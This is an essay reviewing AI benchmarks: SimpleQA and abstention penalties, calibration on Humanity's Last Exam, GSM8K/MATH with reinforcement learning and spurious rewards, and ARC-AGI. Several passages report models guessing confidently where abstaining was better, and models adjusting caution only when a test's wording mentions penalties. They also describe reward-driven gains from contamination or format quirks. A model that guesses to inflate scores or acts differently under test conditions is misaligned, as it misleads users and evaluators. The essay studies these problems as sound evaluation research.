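OpenAI, where Kalai and several of his co-authors worked, had already published a test with a separate grade for abstention. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, wanted to find out whether models "know what they know". Their benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Unlike TruthfulQA, it doesn't concentrate on popular misconceptions. The question writers kept a question only if OpenAI's models got at least one of four answers wrong. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

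To combine these grades into one number, Wei and colleagues suggested an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that a model gets right, and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. This simplifies to:

F = 2 × right answers / (questions + attempts)

They acknowledged that the F-score still encourages some guessing. One more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half of the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing when it is only 21% sure. They therefore also suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers. The first four columns below come from their results, and the last two show the score per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer.

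| | Right | Not attempted | Wrong | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 | −53.7 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on accuracy and F-score, but loses under either penalty. With a penalty of 3, Claude 3 Haiku scores highest of the four models because it rarely answered, even though it got very few questions right. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would score 0 and beat all four. Penalties therefore create their own distortion by rewarding models for not answering, so designers should also publish the share of right answers.

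The comparison is also a little unfair, since nobody had told the models about a penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stating the rule in the question. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows points per 100 SimpleQA questions, without and then with this method.

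| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The first column supports their main argument. The method prevents many errors but lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason not to use it. The second column shows that a penalty removes this disincentive even if the question doesn't mention the penalty. If the question does state the rule, the models also adjust to it. GPT-5's score rose from 5 points to 18 without any special method.

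Kalai and colleagues also report an improvement when the question states that there is no penalty, but this is weaker evidence because they used a different method there. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

### Training for the threshold

A stated threshold can become another target for training. A developer could teach a model to abstain whenever a question mentions penalties, but leave it as overconfident as before in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify a threshold, so tests that don't state one are closer to real use.

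Moon's experiments suggest that this is a serious problem, at least for small models. He tested 12 versions of four open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

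A model that is less than 50% sure of nearly everything should abstain at all of these thresholds, so a flat abstention rate doesn't prove that a model ignores the threshold. But without the extra line, the models abstained 5.5 points less at the higher threshold, which is inconsistent with following the rule with fixed beliefs.

Moon then trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It answered 17% of the questions at a threshold of 0.3, which it had not seen in training, and 31% at the stricter threshold of 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds made the model respond to them more sensibly, but the same line again undid its caution. A test that always used the same wording would not have shown this effect.

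The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that a model's abstention can depend on its confidence even without a stated rule. Gemma 27B tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%.

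Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, rescaled this confidence using labelled questions, and withheld the answer if the rescaled confidence was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line, as long as the labelled questions came from the same collection as the test. When he rescaled on one collection of trivia questions and tested on another with more obscure subjects, at a threshold of 0.75, the method did worse than never answering. Rescaling can therefore fail under distribution shift.

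### Calibration in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, thought that models should at least recognise their uncertainty on questions this hard. They asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and calculated a root mean square calibration error. This resembles the ECE, but squares the gaps so that large ones count for more:

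RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₘ / N) × (acc(m) − conf(m))² )

The first models tested on HLE had calibration errors between 73% and 89%, with accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4%. They were badly overconfident on HLE, but the test exaggerates how overconfident they are in general. The designers had kept only questions that several leading models failed, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary exam questions could therefore look overconfident on HLE.

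Calibration error can also fall because a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence is no better matched to its accuracy on each question. A model that always states 92% confidence has an error of about 89 points if it is right 3% of the time, and 46 points if it is right 46% of the time. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists May 2026 results in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and a 51% calibration error. Its higher accuracy could explain all of the improvement over the models of early 2025. Comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. GPT-5.4 Pro had 44% accuracy and an error of only 38%, so it was probably better calibrated than Gemini.

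Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, though withholding those answers would have been better. Other designers have nevertheless copied the measure. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), for example, uses it to check how well models predict whether their proofs in theoretical computer science will be accepted. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind HLE, says it wants to emphasise calibration but ranks models on the HLE leaderboard by accuracy, so a developer who wants to top the leaderboard still has no reason to make a model less confident.

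### Whether laboratories changed course

Reporting has changed a little. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a "net score", which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But they note that SimpleQA's users often make accuracy the headline figure, against its designers' intentions, and cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

It is harder to tell whether anyone changed their training because of the argument. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is much more cautious than its earlier o4-mini, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, a month before the preprint. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 76.8% to 20.8% and right answers from 20.6% to 16.0%, while abstentions rose from 2.6% to 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to answer, the models got about the same share right (21.8% for GPT-5-mini and 20.2% for o4-mini). So GPT-5-mini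 made fewer errors almost entirely because it abstained more. Its abstentions were sensible, since only about 9% of the extra answers it gave under that instruction were right. The case also shows that a developer will sometimes accept a lower accuracy score to reduce hallucinations.

OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 was much less cautious. The commentary site Live in the Future points out that it came out two days after the *Nature* paper and had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, including those it declines to answer. The test's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%,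 but came third on the main score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The table compares GPT-5.5 with two leaders in Artificial Analysis's later ranking. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published accuracy and main score. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy wasn't among the top three, so it was 66% or less.

| | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Main score |
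| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5.5 mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered no more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but took first place by abstaining more often. The main score rewards both improvements, whereas the hallucination rate on its own can be misleading. In another 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

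## Mathematics problems as a test of reasoning

Most mathematics benchmarks give points only for right answers. A program can apply this rule to millions of answers, so developers can use it for training as well as for testing. Two tests from 2021, GSM8K and MATH, became central to research on reasoning in language models. The models have since become much better at reasoning, but many smaller studies reported gains that depended partly on using one family of models and on tests with very few questions.

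### What the designers wanted

GSM8K consists of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic to solve. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must work out how many each person gets. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wanted to "diagnose the failures of current models and support research". They kept the problems easy enough for a bright middle school student because models that wrote fluent prose still failed at them. A single mistake early in a solution usually made the whole solution wrong.

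For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) chose 12,500 harder problems from high school competitions to test whether a model could find an approach to a problem rather than carry out a familiar procedure. The models they tried scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

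Both teams argued that building larger models would not be enough. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from existing models and estimated that solving 80% of GSM8K would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model had. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40% on MATH would take 10³⁵ parameters. They concluded that progress would probably need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community", a more direct request than benchmark papers usually make.

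### Verifiers and written steps

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a new method along with their test. A model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and a second model, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be right. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained on the same problems. OpenAI reported in its announcement that its system scored 55% and a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Accuracy fell when the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, probably because it rated some of the extra wrong ones too highly.

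Scores depended heavily on whether models wrote out the steps. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the smaller model to give only the final answer, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. On MATH, however, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models did worse if they wrote a solution first. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models could solve many more word problems if the prompt included a few worked solutions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) included this method, known as chain-of-thought prompting, as an optional setting for MATH.

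Developers then began to train models on the results of the models' own written reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, made this approach famous.

### How the scoring rule became the reward

The designers of MATH wanted to avoid approximate scores such as BLEU, so every reference solution ends with a boxed answer in a standard form. A program can then compare a model's boxed answer with the correct one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this kind of check during training. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) contrasts this method with training on human judgements, which are less exact.

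A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the cookie problem, and two of them end with the right answer, 6. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. It then calculates each solution's advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right solutions have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes each token (a word or part of a word) in the right solutions slightly more likely and each one in the wrong solutions slightly less likely. A rule called clipping limits how far one batch of solutions can move these probabilities. The developer then repeats the process with other problems. If all eight solutions are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

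The reward depends only on the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and these are rewarded too. A right answer also goes unrewarded when the reference answer is wrong. In one of the three example problems in their paper, six people at a party drink 22 of 36 sodas. The printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gives 11 as the number left over, so a model that answered 14 would get no reward. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems had serious errors.

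*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that better answers do not always mean better reasoning. But it also reports that training a model on the hardest MATH problems raised accuracy from 11% to 56% and improved two measures of reasoning quality.

### A real gain in reasoning

Leading models have long since saturated both tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports that even a model with 7 billion parameters scored 94.1% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. That model had learned from solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 also had far fewer than 10³⁵ parameters. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another 7-billion-parameter model that came close to a perfect score after training with rewards for right answers.

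Designers have moved on to harder tests, such as FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. AI systems now also solve open research problems, whose solutions they can't have memorised. This is much better evidence of general reasoning than any GSM8K score, and it means the designers got what they wanted.

The benchmarks' contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI collected GSM8K to evaluate its own methods, and companies had good commercial reasons to improve their models' reasoning anyway. But the two datasets gave other researchers thousands of training problems with checkable answers, as well as a shared measure of progress.

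Researchers also disagree about what the training adds. In a controlled comparison, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO made a model reliable at problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but did not expand the range of problems it could solve at all. Such claims are difficult to test because a model can solve a new problem by luck. *Phantom Gains* (2026) gave models 128 attempts at each of a set of problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high school students. A control model, tested twice with no training in between, appeared to gain seven new problems, but solved each only once. A model trained on another model's solutions solved eleven new problems at least twice each, including one 49 times, which is far less likely to be luck.

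### Rewards for random and wrong answers

Few university researchers can afford to train the largest models. By 2025, many were testing new training methods on Qwen, a family of freely available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

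| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Anything written in the answer box | 13.8 points |

The coin toss carried no information about mathematics, but it produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The useless rewards mostly failed to improve models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse. Researchers who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have mistaken a quirk of Qwen for a good method. When Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on other families, those methods often failed too.

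Shao and colleagues think clipping stops random rewards from cancelling out, as they otherwise should because a coin toss favours no kind of answer. Once a token's probability has risen past an upper limit, only penalties affect it, and once it has fallen past a lower limit, only rewards do. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below the starting value. A token that starts at 90% can fall past its lower limit of 72%, but it can't reach its upper limit of 108%, because a probability can't exceed 100%. It therefore gets some extra pushes upwards and none downwards, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

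Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and these answers were right much more often than the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. Shao and colleagues also gained 15 points without any training by making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python." In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team reported a gain of 19.4 points from putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt.

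These results suggest that the starting score was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this objection to seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported scores for untrained models that were well below the official or independently measured results, and some trained models scored worse than a properly tested untrained one. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Against that figure, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards shrinks from 29.1 to about 14. The comparison is rough because the two teams tested the model differently, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from learning to handle the test's format.

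### Memorised problems

Another explanation is contamination. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without seeing the whole question. It completed none of the problems in a set published after its release.

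Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved its accuracy steadily. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had worked on MATH-500 by helping the model retrieve memorised answers.

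The evidence of contamination is strong, but contamination may not explain the whole effect. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than their novelty, so a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other. The results on AIME fit the contamination account better. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

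The debate continued into 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation, while *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to differences in prompts and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and considers the question open, partly because some researchers have also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several families of models and including a useless reward as a control, which is sound advice whichever explanation is right.

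### Tests with thirty questions

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points to a model's score. Models generate text partly at random, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that repeating a test with a different random seed could change an AIME 2024 score by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed it by up to 8 points. Many papers had claimed progress based on gains of a few points in a single run.

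Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions and averaged each model's scores over ten runs on each AIME test. The table compares five of them with the models their developers started from. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, and the fifth, OpenThinker, was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
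| Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |
| OpenThinker | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 | 77.1 → 88.3 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS1 and its sister models on several tests disappeared. Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 held up but didn't carry over to the following year's problems. DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved on both years' problems.

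Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model's solutions was more reliable than reinforcement learning. This is fair advice for a small laboratory, but DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to produce the model that OpenThinker imitated. The retests covered small models, so they don't cast doubt on the progress of the leading ones. The ARC Prize, which runs a very different reasoning test, also treated the new reasoning models as a real advance.

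### Whether practice improved

Some papers from 2026 follow much of this advice. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) averages scores over 16 answers per problem on its small tests and calls this standard practice, and *GEOALIGN* (2026) averages over eight answers per problem on AIME. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) tests a Llama model alongside Qwen models and adds the 2026 AIME problems. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training each model three times with different seeds, and its method beat the standard one by about 2 points every time. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports significance tests, including two that found no significant gain on AIME 2025 and 2026.

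Older practices also persist. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists only models derived from Qwen. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three training seeds, but for AIME it relies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model at the centre of the dispute. These individual examples can't show how common either kind of practice is.

Repeated runs are valuable even on a test as large as GSM8K. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports five runs of a new method. One scored 93.6%, about 12 points above the standard method's average, while the other four averaged only about 2 points above it. On MATH-500, the new method did worse than the standard one. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that four variants of GRPO differed by at most 4 points on GSM8K, and that the choice of prompt mattered more.

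Researchers often test whether training on mathematics also improves a model's answers in other subjects, but the scores can depend on where the model writes its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined four pairs of released models, each a model before and after such training. Several widely used scoring programs search for the answer in a box, where the models had learned to put it during training. Before the training, the models often answered in an ordinary sentence, such as "The correct answer is B", and some programs marked this wrong.

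On three multiple-choice tests, the scoring programs measured an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu scored the same responses with a program that accepted either format, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the measured gain came from the format. These models all had about 7 billion parameters. For two models with 32 billion parameters, which other developers had trained differently, almost none of the gain came from the format.

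## ARC-AGI: a test series built to redirect research

François Chollet, then at Google, wanted a test that nobody could prepare for, unlike GSM8K and MATH, which gave researchers thousands of problems to train on. He hoped it would change what AI researchers worked on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he called goals and benchmarks "among the most potent drivers of scientific progress" and introduced a set of grid puzzles. He and others have since turned the puzzles into a series of three tests with annual contests and large prizes.

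### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet thought skill at a task was poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because a developer can give a machine any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. People aren't born knowing chess, so somebody who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program may owe its skill entirely to the people who wrote it.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This efficiency depends on what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to choose a direction, and he didn't claim that his was the only valid one.

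His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if every cell is right.

In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. In the simplified version below, R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell.

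| | First grid | Second grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | R . . . B | . . . R B |
| Example 2 | B . . R R | B R R . . |

The rule "move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move red left or right until it touches blue" fits both. If blue is directly below red in the new grid, most people would move red down, but a program that can only move cells left or right would fail.

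Chollet's measure of how hard it is to generalise from the examples captures this gap:

Generalization difficulty = H(S | E) / H(S)

Here S is the shortest program that solves the whole task, E is the shortest program that handles the examples, and H(S) is the length of S. H(S | E) is the length of the shortest program that turns E into S. If S is 100 characters long and 30 characters of instructions would turn the left-or-right program into S, the difficulty is 0.3. If E already handles the new grid, the difficulty is 0.

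None of this is part of the score, which is the share of puzzles solved. Chollet admitted that he couldn't yet measure the difficulty of each puzzle. The score also doesn't account for how much training a system has had or how much computing it uses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC methods, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in cost by more than a thousandfold.

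Chollet instead tried to control for knowledge and practice through the choice of puzzles. Almost every puzzle has its own rule, and people wrote most of the puzzles by hand so that developers couldn't reconstruct a program that generated them. Solving them takes no language or facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. He kept some of the puzzles secret. He also warned that the test might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts", and planned public contests partly to find them.

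### Rules meant to produce new ideas

In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the contests, to move research away from building ever larger models. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) says that AI systems had been memorising more and more data since 2020 while their generality stayed roughly the same.

The ARC Prize organizers offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of 100 hidden puzzles. Each entry had to run on a single graphics processor in under 12 hours without internet access, which kept out the largest commercial models and limited an entry to about $10 worth of computing. The organizers required winners to publish their code because companies had largely stopped publishing their best research. They also awarded prizes for papers, regardless of how the systems in them scored. In 2025 the best paper won $50,000, twice the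 prize for the highest score. In 2026 the organizers added prizes for the best open-source solutions halfway through the contest (ARC Prize, 2026).

These rules fit the aim well, except that the computing limit covered only the test run. A team could still buy skill, in Chollet's sense, by doing as much training beforehand as it could afford.

### Brute force, test-time training and refinement loops

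The winner of the first contest, in 2020, wrote a library of simple grid operations, and a program tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. Hardly anybody would call this method intelligent, but it solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. No entry based on deep learning got above 1%, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 0% on a public set.

Chollet and colleagues later found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, all by some form of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of the test was not useful for measuring general intelligence. But the hidden puzzles stayed the same until the end of the 2024 contest. By then the best brute-force entry had reached 40%.

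The winning method in 2024 was test-time training. In ordinary use, a language model's parameters stay fixed after training. With test-time training, a program makes many variants of one puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the model on these before it predicts the answer. The program trains a new version of the model for each puzzle. Language models that predicted the answer without this step scored at most 11%.

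Sources give the best result that year as either 55.5% or 53.5%. MindsAI had the higher score but chose not to publish its code, so the prize went to the ARChitects, who had the lower one. The open-source rule had a drawback here, since MindsAI had pioneered the method for ARC and kept its best version private. But other teams had developed their own versions, and later entrants could build on the published ones.

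In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that people took about 300 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first set. The ARChitects improved their system considerably but scored only 16.5%. The winner, NVIDIA's team NVARC, scored 24.0% by combining test-time training with a large number of artificially generated puzzles.

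Chollet had tried to prevent this in 2019 by aiming for puzzles that "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data". But by 2024 researchers had released a collection of 400,000 artificial puzzles. NVARC's method may have really adapted to each puzzle, but some of its skill came from practice that wasn't reflected in the score.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats. In one version, a language model writes a program and then revises it. The company Poetiq ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop and raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues also count test-time training as a refinement loop, since it improves a model's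 parameters step by step. This makes the term broad enough to cover nearly every method that did well.

The paper prizes rewarded ideas that judging by score alone would have missed. The best paper in 2025 described a network with only 7 million parameters that repeatedly revised its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the leading commercial models, but it was a tiny fraction of their size. Another winner used a network with 76,000 parameters that started untrained and learned only from the puzzle it was solving. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

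Systems without neural networks improved too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports a program that solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed entry in 2025 scored about the same on the hidden puzzles.

### Whether the series changed research

The number of participants is the simplest evidence that ARC attracted researchers. The 2026 figures come from a news report, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

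| | Teams | Papers submitted for prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 913 | |
| 2024 | 1,430 | 47 |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 90 |
| 2026 | 8,466 in two contests | 708 |

The number of teams hardly increased between 2024 and 2025, while the number of papers nearly doubled, as the organisers wanted. The jump in 2026 is harder to interpret because there were two contests and more prize money, and coding agents had made it much easier to produce an entry. None of the figures shows what these people would otherwise have worked on.

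Better evidence of ARC's influence comes from organisations that had little reason to care about the prizes. Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven efforts to solve ARC by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, and were surprised that startups would change their plans for it. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models.

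The rise of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, is the hardest case to judge. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 computing limit of a separate public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Ordinary language models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, so familiarity with the format may have helped. But the designers had published those puzzles for people to learn from, and the test used different ones.

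According to ARC Prize (2025), the test "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning systems. This is fair for o3 but overstated for OpenAI's earlier o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model. o1-preview scored 18%, only slightly above the 14% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model.

Little evidence suggests that ARC caused this development. OpenAI released o1-preview only three months after the first ARC Prize opened, and the foundation traces the method to research on written reasoning from 2022 and to later projects inside OpenAI. As with mathematics, companies had commercial reasons to train on problems with checkable answers. ARC probably did more to steer independent researchers and startups towards test-time training, while at the large companies it mainly measured a change that was already under way.

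It was also an early test of Chollet's forecast. He was right that larger models alone wouldn't solve ARC. But in 2024 he and his colleagues had noticed that entries using about 1,000 times as much computing scored no better than the contest winners, and they suggested that massive computing might be unnecessary. Less than two months after the contest closed, o3 beat every entry, and it scored higher still when OpenAI spent more on computing.

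### Gemini and the colour code

ARC's data files store each colour as a number from 0 to 9. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model received grids of numbers and a prompt that didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, Gemini still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the same colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that Gemini had learned from a lot of ARC material. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen any hidden puzzles, since the public puzzles use the same code. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had trained Gemini on ARC deliberately or how much that training had helped.

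They were more worried about a kind of preparation that doesn't require a leak. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles in the ARC style, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in a hidden set of the same kind, so it can score well with little need to adapt to anything new.

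They conclude that keeping tasks secret is no longer enough, and that hidden tasks must differ in kind from the public ones. A designer who follows this rule can no longer give developers a representative sample to practise on, and has to keep inventing tasks unlike anything already published.

Even a system with no such practice might be good at ARC and little else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet raised much the same concern in 2019, when he listed the lack of evidence on validity among ARC's weaknesses. *PotARCin* (2026) asks the narrower question of whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles.

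### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third test, released in March 2026, replaced puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

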